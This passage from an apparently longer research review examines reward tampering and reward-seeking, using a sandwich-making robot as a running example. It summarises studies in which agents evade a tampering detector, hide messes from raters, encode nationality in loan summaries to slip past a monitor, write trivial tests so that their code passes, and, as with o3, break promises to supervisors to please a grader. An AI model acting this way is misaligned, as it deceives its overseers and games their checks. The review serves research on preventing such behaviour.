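A goal photograph shows the robot's arm as well as the object, so a planner can get close to it by matching only the arm. Zholus and colleagues built a simulated test that removes this shortcut. The robot has to push an object, but its arm is in the same position in the starting and goal images, which differ only in where the object is. None of their models succeeded at all until training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Models could move the arm to a target position with only about a hundredth of that. An attempt at pushing counted as a success if the object moved towards its target, even if it didn't get there.

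Features learned by prediction can fail to capture where objects are. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied LeWorldModel, a system that trains its encoder and predictor together to predict its own future features. It solves 98% of the usual block-pushing tasks, but in scenes with several small objects it succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials. The positions of the objects and of the disc the planner controls could not be read from the features. Random actions changed only 0.37% of the image per step, so the system could ignore the moving parts and lose little accuracy. Doubling the size of the objects didn't help, but making them move more easily and making the disc larger and faster raised success from 0.5% to 53%.

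The fix was an extra training task in which a small network had to infer the robot's action from two successive sets of features. This forced the encoder to keep information about movement, and average success rose to 35%. Most of that came from moving the disc to a marked zone, which succeeded in 99% of trials, compared with 16% for the harder pushing tasks.

Favouring slow features, as the limit on jumps does, can make the problem worse. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested features on scenes with three dots, one of them stationary and another moved by the agent's actions. Two methods that learned by predicting features captured only the stationary dot, while a method that reconstructed the image also captured the dot the agent moved. Taylor and colleagues wanted features that predict observations, which is closer to reconstructing the image. But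 the walls are the slowest thing in view in a kitchen, so a preference for slow features could still favour them over the sandwich.

Whether a network keeps a feature also depends on what else that feature helps predict. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, gives the example of a traffic light. Its colour may be hard to predict, but it helps predict whether cars will stop, so a network that learns by predicting features can still keep it. Such a network might likewise keep a feature for a sandwich if it helped predict the reading on a scale or what people in the room did next.

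Developers can also use physical measurements to train the features. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained features to reflect the scene's physical configuration and motion as well as the robot's actions. Adding the physical information raised the success rate on all four simulated tasks, to 98% on block pushing and 87% on moving a cube. The method needs a record of the physical state during training, which is easy to get from a simulator but mostly unavailable in a real kitchen.

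### When a close match misses the goal

Even if the features include the object, the distance between features may predict the outcome poorly. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) carried out the candidate plans from searches with DINO-WM and a related model. In a maze task with a small search, the final set of plans included a successful one in 90% of episodes, but the plan with the best score succeeded in only 56%.

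To find the cause, they also scored each plan by the features of the image it actually led to, which removes any prediction error. This eliminated most of the bad choices in the maze. It made little difference on the block-pushing task, so the distance measure itself caused the bad choices there.

The planner's search is one cause of such errors. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a planner looking for the smallest predicted distance will keep selecting plans whose distance the model underestimates, even if such errors are rare in the recorded data. A sandwich robot could therefore choose a plan that seems to end with a sandwich only because its predictor is wrong. This would be an honest mistake, even though the search favours such mistakes.

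So far, though, more search has helped. In Zhang and Li's block-pushing task, a much larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. Some failures come from weak search methods rather than from the features. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a different way of sampling actions that beat the original planner in all nine combinations of model and task tested. These experiments show no sign of the tipping point Taylor described, but the planners had few ways to score well without doing the task.

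Distance to the goal also misleads a planner that can't look far enough ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator, which made every prediction perfect, and scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but 41% of the time when the target was twenty steps away, because useful actions often lead away from the goal at first, as when a gripper has to move into position before it can grasp.

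Making a sandwich involves many such detours. Opening a cupboard does little to make the room look like the goal photograph, while putting a printed copy of the photograph in front of the lens produces a close match at once. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead might therefore choose the printed copy, even if it would choose to make the sandwich when planning further ahead. Intermediate goals reduce this problem. With the learned model, Alrasheed and colleagues raised success on distant goals from 30% to 76% by supplying images from an expert's attempt, each five steps ahead of the last. But someone has to provide those images, and each could also be faked with a printed copy.

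The closest example of a fake in this research is an attack from outside the agent. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) changed the goal image given to LeWorldModel by at most 4 parts in 255 per pixel, too little for a person to notice. In successful attacks, the planner moved the block next to a false target chosen by the attacker. Random noise of twice the size did no harm. So two images that look the same to a person can have features that represent different outcomes. A planner that could alter what its own camera sees might exploit the same weakness, but Bhosikar and colleagues tested only an attack on the goal image.

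In these experiments, the planner could move an arm, a ball or a block, but it had no way to make the camera show a finished task when the task was unfinished. The success rates therefore correspond to phase one of Arbital's toy problem, in which a good score means the real result was achieved.

Phase two would not be hard to build. An experimenter could leave a print of the goal photograph within the gripper's reach and train the predictor on added recordings of the arm holding pictures up to the camera. The formula already implies that a planner that compares single images will pick up the print whenever it expects this to produce a closer match than doing the task.

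## The view that better ratings can carry the task

Designed utility functions and goal photographs are attempts to do without a rater. Other researchers keep the rater and try to improve the ratings. In their view, it doesn't matter if a robot could fake a good rating in principle, as long as faking is harder than doing the task. As robots become more capable, developers can keep faking harder by giving raters better tools, more time and more sensors.

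In the toy problem, whose figures are invented, a small improvement in the ratings might be enough. Honest work earned the reward on 80% of tries and the fake on 95%. Suppose an extra check exposes a fraction $d$ of the fakes, and the robot gets nothing for those. Faking then earns $0.95(1-d)$, which is less than 0.80 once $d$ passes about 16%, so exposing one fake in six would make honest work the better choice. If the robot also loses one full reward for each exposed fake, exposing one in twelve is enough.

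This assumes that $d$ stays the same while the robot learns. But if the robot's fakes vary, training strengthens the ones that pass. Taylor and colleagues doubted for this reason that ever more elaborate sensors would scale, and an experiment in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) supports them. Agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world that stored each reward as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could change its reward by pushing the blocks. The team trained a network to estimate the probability of this kind of tampering, penalised the agent according to the estimate, and ended the episode when the estimate passed 50%.

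On a tampering agent that had never trained against it, the detector ended 98% of episodes and caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it eventually learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without setting off the detector. Without a detector, the tampering rate was 78%.

Defenders of better ratings can reply that some tasks can be checked in ways that are hard to fake. A wax sandwich can pass a camera check and perhaps a weight check, but not being cut open or eaten. An object that passed all these tests would in effect be a sandwich, and the easiest way to produce it would be to make a real one. This reply works well against fake objects but poorly against an agent that takes the rating button from the rater, because giving the rater more sensors doesn't make the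 button harder to take.

Other tasks have no such check. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels, which might plagiarise an existing novel and reword it. This is easier to do than to detect, so a rater can be cleverer than the system and still miss it. They describe Paul Christiano's suggestion that the system output a report with each action to help the rater judge it. A sandwich robot's report might list where each ingredient came from. The report has to be informative even when it lowers the rating, so developers would have to reward it separately. Nobody knows what form it should take to expose kinds of cheating that the developers haven't thought of.

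### Raters who see only part of the outcome

Ratings can go wrong even if nobody interferes with the rater and the rater reasons sensibly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters see only part of what an agent did. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of an attempt $s$, and $o(s)$ the part of it that the rater sees. The rater gives each possible attempt $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o(s))$ and judges by the average:

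$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s').$$

With enough comparisons, training favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$. The developers wanted the highest average $G$, written $J$. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's attempts, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a policy that is truly best:

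- **Deceptive inflation:** $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. The agent gets better ratings and the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** $E^-$ and $J$ are both lower. The agent gives up real performance to show the rater how well it has done.

They prove that if the policy with the best ratings is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not get the best ratings, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It follows from the identity

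$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

The policy with the best ratings has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Then either $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

The sandwich robot can also illustrate inflation, again with invented numbers. The rater sees only a picture of the plate at the end. A sandwich is worth 1 and an untouched plate is worth 0. The robot succeeds on 60% of tries and otherwise leaves a mess on the plate, which is worth −1. It can also sweep a mess onto the floor, out of the picture, which is worth −1.5 because it is worse for the household. A rater who sees an empty plate thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot has hidden a mess and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the rater gives the plate −0.15.

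| Policy | True value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and leave any mess in view | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Try, and sweep any mess onto the floor | 0 | 0.54 |
| Never try | 0 | −0.15 |

Training on these ratings teaches the robot to sweep. That would change only if the rater thought an empty plate meant a hidden mess more than two thirds of the time.

As an example of overjustification, suppose the robot always succeeds and packs the sandwich in a closed lunchbox, where it stays fresh and is worth 1. The rater sees only the box and thinks it has a 50% chance of containing a sandwich, so the rating is 0.5. The robot can instead unwrap the sandwich and turn it in front of the camera for several minutes. By then the sandwich is dry and worth only 0.7, but the rater can see it and rates it 0.7. Because this rating is higher, the robot learns to display the sandwich and let it dry out.

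A more trusting rater would not solve this. If the rater is 90% sure that a closed box contains a sandwich, the robot will leave the box closed, but an empty box will get the same rating as a full one. If making a sandwich takes any effort that counts against the robot, training will favour the empty box. Lang and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulation of an agent that installs software. The agent printed long logs that the user did not want to read when the rater was suspicious, and skipped the installation when the rater was trusting.

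Developers who know what raters see and believe can correct for it when they learn the reward from the ratings. In four test cases where the usual method failed, this correction led to the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, two outcomes looked the same to the rater, so the ratings could be used to learn only a weighted average of their values. Similarly, if no rater could tell a wax sandwich from a real one, correcting for the raters' beliefs could not recover which sandwich people wanted.

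Lang and colleagues suggest, among other things, mixing easy partial views with full ones that take more work. An inspector might search the whole kitchen after one attempt in twenty. This would also teach the rater how often an empty plate means a mess on the floor, and once the rater's estimate passed two thirds, the agent would no longer gain by sweeping. The inspections help only if they show what the ordinary view leaves out.

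### Approval before the act

Other proposals change what people rate, or when. Christiano's approval-directed agents, proposed in 2014, choose the action that a person would rate most highly. In the simplest version, the robot describes an action and the person scores it before the robot acts. If the robot proposes taking the button, the person can still score the proposal honestly, because the robot doesn't have the button yet.

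This requires a person to judge every action in advance. Decoupled approval, the method that Uesato and colleagues propose, gets much the same protection without making the robot wait. At each step the policy supplies two actions, drawn independently. The robot carries out one of them, $a$, and the rater scores the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the score:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

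Here $\delta(s,k)$ is the rater's honest approval of action $k$ in situation $s$, and $c$ is the amount the robot added to the score by tampering. This amount depends on $a$, the action the robot took. Since $k$ is independent of $a$, the tampering raises the scores of all possible actions equally, so its effect on training averages out to zero.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to work on the sandwich, which deserves a score of 1, or to press a button that adds 10 to any score, which deserves 0. If the rater scores the action the robot takes, working gets 1 and pressing gets 10, so the robot learns to press. Under decoupled approval, the robot presses the button half the time, whichever action the rater is scoring, so the button adds an average of 5 to both actions' scores. Working then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the robot learns to work.

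The table gives results from the apple-collecting world, where small apples were worth 1 each and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The approval agents here used a policy-gradient method.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
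| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Approval already covers an action's long-term value, so agents trained on it look only one step ahead. Without decoupling, they tampered with blocks they came across on their way to the apples but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In a version based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12% and raised the return from 9.5 to 11.9.

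Decoupled approval led to about 7% less return in one version and 20% less in the other than the agent with secure rewards achieved. The drawbacks could be much greater with human raters. The approval scores in the experiment came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. People would have to score actions that the robot never carries out, without seeing what they lead to.

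The proof also requires that tampering raise every score by the same amount. It fails if an action improves the rater's opinion of that particular action, for example if the robot persuades the rater that pressing buttons is good. Decoupling also doesn't correct a rater's honest mistakes. A rater who takes the wax model for bread will approve of reaching for it, whichever action the robot carries out.

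### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the same short-sightedness and apply it to plans that nobody can see through. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if good rewards follow it at any later step. MONA counts only what the action earns at its own step $i$:

$$r_i^{\text{MONA}} = r_i^{I} + r_i^{A},$$

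where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the robot first turns the camera towards the wall, which earns nothing, and then collects a reward for an empty plate. In ordinary training, that reward also reinforces turning the camera. MONA reinforces turning the camera only if the overseer approves of that step itself. The overseer can withhold approval because they can't see how the step helps to make a sandwich, even if they don't recognise it as the start of a trick.

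In one experiment close to this case, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. The developers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box. MONA also corrected a policy that had already learned to block the camera every time.

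Farquhar and colleagues ran two further experiments with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for correct tests and for passing them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent would answer a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then writing a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate tests of its programs.

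In the other, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

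$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The ordinary agent scored more than this without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to read that tone when deciding. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

Under MONA, however, the agent can learn only plans that make sense to its overseer. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a famous move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They do not measure this loss on a realistic task. They advise against using MONA on current systems, for which they consider monitoring a better first step. In the grid experiment, when approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to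 do the task well.

MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that fits into one step. OpenAI's gripper would probably have fooled an overseer who approved each movement from the same flat image. Developers can shorten the steps until they can judge each one, but a very capable agent's steps might have to be extremely short to be safe.

### Ratings after the consequences

People can change their rating of something once they have experienced the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, a language model simulates what the shopper buys and whether it meets their needs before the advice is rated. The simulation does not rely on the chatbot's claims about what the product can do, so exaggerating does not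 earn it a better rating.

Liang and colleagues scored a purchase −1 if it lacked a feature the shopper needed and up to 1, depending on the price, if it was suitable. Buying nothing scored 0. With simulated shoppers, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its advice had an average value of −0.71. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the value of the advice was 0.18. When the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes, the value was still 0.12.

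The team then tested two chatbots on 200 people. The table compares the results.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Satisfaction fell sharply among simulated shoppers but barely fell among real people. A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. However, the method requires a simulation that covers the important consequences, and Liang and colleagues expect this to be harder when those consequences unfold over many stages.

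Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that approval never depend on outcomes. In the loan task, they tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but it soon learned to sway the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

The two methods guard against different failures. Waiting for someone to eat the sandwich exposes the wax model, which might fool an overseer who judges the robot's movements in advance. But it also rewards any earlier action that improves the eater's verdict, including a bribe. If the robot can influence the eater, approval in advance is safer. Developers could also use the eater's verdict only to decide whether to deploy the robot, not to train it. Uesato and colleagues suggest using tampering detectors this way to avoid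 teaching the agent to get past them.

### When a model rates the robot

Robotics developers increasingly use vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to rate robots' attempts at a task. These models rate some attempts too high and others too low, as the examples from *RoboReward* showed.

How much such errors matter depends on where they fall. Suppose a model passes a fraction $f$ of failures and rejects a fraction $n$ of successes, whatever the robot does. If the robot's true success rate is $s$, its average score is

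$$s(1-n) + (1-s)f = f + s\,(1-n-f).$$

A model that wrongly passes 20% of failures and wrongly fails 20% of successes gives an average score of $0.2 + 0.6s$, where $s$ is the robot's real success rate. The score still rises with real success, so the errors slow learning without changing what the robot learns. But if the model is right about everything except wax sandwiches, which it always passes, and these make up 1% of the attempts in the developers' test, its measured accuracy is 99%. A robot that serves a real sandwich on 80% of tries can still score higher by always serving wax, and as it learns to do so, the model's accuracy on the robot's attempts falls towards zero. An error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to the error rate during training.

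The drawer experiments in *CriticHack* (2026) are the clearest case so far of robot policies exploiting such a judge. A slightly better judge would not have prevented this. By the formula that Luo and colleagues used, a choice becomes more common as long as its score is above the policy's average, which started at 0.32. Lowering the wrong drawer's score from 0.61 to 0.45 would have cut its initial rate of growth by more than half, but the robot would still have chosen it more often at first. That choice would start to decline once the policy improved enough for its average to pass 0.45, but by then the robot might have picked up the habit.

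The control training, which used the simulator's own record of the drawer, shows that a better measurement can help robots at their present level of ability. A magnetic switch inside a real drawer could cheaply provide much the same information, and would probably have prevented most of this failure. The robots in the experiment could not alter the record, but a robot with a magnet and a good enough world-model could learn to trip the switch while the drawer was shut.

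## Does training on rewards produce agents that seek reward?

Whether a robot would trip the drawer switch on purpose depends on what its training taught it to pursue, and the earlier views differ on what that would be. Cohen expects a capable enough learner to choose its actions by the reward they will bring. Turner expects rewards to strengthen whatever concepts guided the rewarded actions, such as "sandwich". Byrnes thinks either can happen, depending on the learning rule and the order of events. The argument relied mainly on thought experiments and theorems until 2026, when researchers began to measure reward-seeking directly in language models.

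### What a robot could learn from good ratings

Suppose a robot has earned good ratings for thousands of sandwiches, all of them on white plates. It may have come to value the task itself, and want there to be a sandwich. It may instead value a feature that went with the task, such as a white plate with something on it. Or it may seek reward, acting on some idea of what the rater will reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, a theoretical paper from 2023, uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for the goals that fit the rewards an agent received. All three of the robot's possible goals are in this set as long as the ratings are right and the plates are white.

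*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports a well-known case of an agent learning the wrong feature. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), the agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. This was not reward-seeking, because an agent that understood the scoring and wanted the reward would go wherever the coin was.

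The usual remedy is to add training cases in which the feature varies independently of the task, such as levels with the coin in different places or sandwiches served on plates of every colour. This may not work against reward-seeking, because an agent that correctly anticipates the rater will go for the coin wherever it is. It will earn full reward in each new case, so the updates won't penalise its reward-seeking.

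### Teaching a model false beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and their colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and at OpenAI. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), looks for a difference that ordinary training hides. If a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, then changing what it thinks should change what it does. (A grader is a rater, here usually a program that scores the model's answers.)

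Capable models are suspicious of statements put in their instructions to change their beliefs. GPT-5.5 was given a coding task in which the grader and the users wanted different styles. It took the contrast as a sign that it was being tested and wrote what the users wanted. A model can also act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, so reading its written reasoning is not enough to tell what it believes.

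The team therefore changed the beliefs by further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, set in a world where the grader has a certain preference, and then trained the model under study to predict this text. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

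Giving a model one false belief still leaves its motive ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts to use it. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. This kind of inference did occur in one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required a certain style, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

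To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that the other authority $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that have the feature, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

In a sandwich version, the rater might prefer sandwiches cut into triangles while the household prefers squares. The table gives invented figures for how often three robots would cut triangles.

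| What guides the robot | Rater wants triangles, household wants squares | Rater wants squares, household wants triangles | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the household wants | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| A habit from training | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| What the rater rewards | 90% | 10% | +80 points |

For most comparisons the team used log-odds in place of percentages:

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R(G_f, D_{\neg f})}{1-R(G_f, D_{\neg f})} - \log\frac{R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}{1-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}.$$

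A feature that already appears in 98% of answers can increase by only two percentage points, however strongly the model responds to the grader. Log-odds correct for this, because a given difference in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor at any starting rate.

### What happened during o3's training

The main subject was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The team used four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. All four came from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European regulation. The team trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover three features,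 six pairs of authorities and two directions.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against every other authority. The gap changed comparatively little when two other authorities opposed each other without the grader, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to anything they read. The growth was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on some other tests, including longer exercises where the model worked as an agent.

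Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to complete its work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

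| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 early in training and by nearly 70 late in training. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

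The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted completion did not make the model less honest than it already was. The large change came from the opposite belief. Both sets of documents also discussed honesty at length, which probably made the model more honest in general. On the early checkpoint, both beliefs lowered the rate of broken promises well below where it had started. Comparing the two copies removes most of this effect, and the gap between them grew.

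The late checkpoint's reasoning sometimes shows it choosing to satisfy the grader. In one example, which the team picked for its clarity, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it kept its word, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. In another case, without any false documents, a user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

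### Whether the method measures reward-seeking

A gap like this could come from a quirk of the documents. Højmark and colleagues therefore tried the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The team attributes this to that version's training, which had the weakest effect of the three, and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it also means a small gap on a single test is weak evidence about a model's motive.

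Two more models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, had been trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on coding tasks where they could cheat. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. After this training, gpt-oss-120b's grader gap for one style feature, averaged over the three opposing authorities, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, while Kimi K2.5's rose only from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had picked up cheating faster and reasoned about reward more openly.

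The documents did not mention editing test files, so a model that had learned only to edit them would have had no reason to change its quotation marks. The result suggests that training on one way of cheating can produce a broader tendency to do what the grader rewards. But Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat while responding little to the code style the grader rewards, at least as measured by this method.

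Other evidence comes from the internal activity of a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this activity distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from harder ones. The distinction grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. So at least some of the time, thoughts about the grader helped produce the reward, which is when training would strengthen them on Turner's account.

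### An attempt to repeat the result

On 4 December 2026, a participant in ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, published *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear.

One of several possible reasons is that reinforcement learning did not make Olmo 3 a reward-seeker. OpenAI probably gave o3, a leading commercial model, much more reinforcement learning on more varied tasks than Olmo 3 received. Olmo 3 was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers before its reinforcement learning, whereas the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. Any of these differences could matter, and they can't be separated with only one run of each model.

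The method may also have missed something. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable measurements, and they warn that on a new model it would be unclear whether a null result was due to the model or the recipe. Models sometimes recall the planted facts when asked directly but fail to use them in a task. vigji has published the code, documents and outputs, so others can check for this.

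Olmo 3 does pick up some awareness of testing. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differ only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version remarks roughly twice as often that someone may be evaluating it, though earlier training on pairs of answers had made such remarks collapse. If the null result holds up, Olmo 3 learned more about being graded without coming to care more about the grade.

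The growth of reward-seeking in o3 is a finding from one run of one model family. It shows that training for ability can produce reward-seeking as a side effect, but how often this happens is unknown.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong essay, offers a toy model of when reward-seeking should spread. It divides attempts at a task into those in which the agent reasons about reward and those in which it relies on task-specific skills. With enough practice, both kinds can succeed every time.

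The core of the idea fits in one equation. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, $s_R$ their success rate, and $s_L$ the success rate of the rest. The average reward is $p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$. If training adjusts the log-odds $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ to raise this average, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(s_R - s_L),$$

with time in units that make the learning rate 1. Reward-seeking spreads while it succeeds more often than the alternative. It also spreads slowly when it is rare, because the agent seldom tries it and training has little to reinforce.

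On a single task, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may start with a skill gap, meaning it already works better, or it may have greater learnability, meaning practice improves it faster, so that it overtakes the task-specific skill. Otherwise the task-specific skill catches up, the difference $s_R - s_L$ falls to zero and $p$ stops growing. This would probably happen to a robot that makes only sandwiches, because it gets so much practice at spreading butter that a theory of the rater soon adds nothing.

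Variety changes this because what an agent learns on one task can carry over to others. Working out what the rater wants applies to every task that has a rater, while skill at spreading butter helps little with folding shirts. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the agent at first reasons about reward in 1% of attempts. These attempts succeed 90% of the time and the others 70%, but practice closes the gap by 1% of its remaining size per unit of time. Suppose also that a change in the log-odds on one task produces a tenth of that change on each other task, and that task-specific skills do not transfer. With $N$ similar tasks, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by $1 + 0.1(N-1)$.

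| Number of tasks | Final share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 60 | 96% |

The change is abrupt, with the final share of attempts in which the agent reasons about reward passing one half at about 45 tasks. If the agent starts out reasoning about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, reaching that point takes about 500 tasks. The full model in *Physics of RL* behaves similarly. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over. The boundary is close to a straight line when initial frequency and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

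This makes Cohen's example of the agent that plays one unfamiliar game after another more precise. It may also explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differ, though nobody has measured the skill gap or the transfer in either model.

The essay acknowledges that its model is simplified. The model assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does nothing for an agent that also thinks about reward, which is unrealistic, and it divides all attempts into just two types. In the replies, one reader suggests that the model should include the effort each skill takes. If reasoning about reward works only on top of ordinary competence, an agent might do better to put its effort into becoming more competent. The same reader points out that arithmetic also transfers widely and is not reward-seeking. This seems to me the more serious difficulty, because the argument applies to any thought that is useful on many tasks,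 including "what does this person actually want?" Where ratings are accurate, that question serves an agent about as well as "what will the rater reward?", which has an advantage only where the ratings are wrong.

### Tests of the selection equation

The quantity $(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$ in the equation is the amount by which reward-seeking attempts beat the agent's average. Luo and colleagues explained the spread of the wrong drawer with the same kind of comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it to the training of a language model. There, the push that a behaviour gets from each batch of training is

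$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar A,$$

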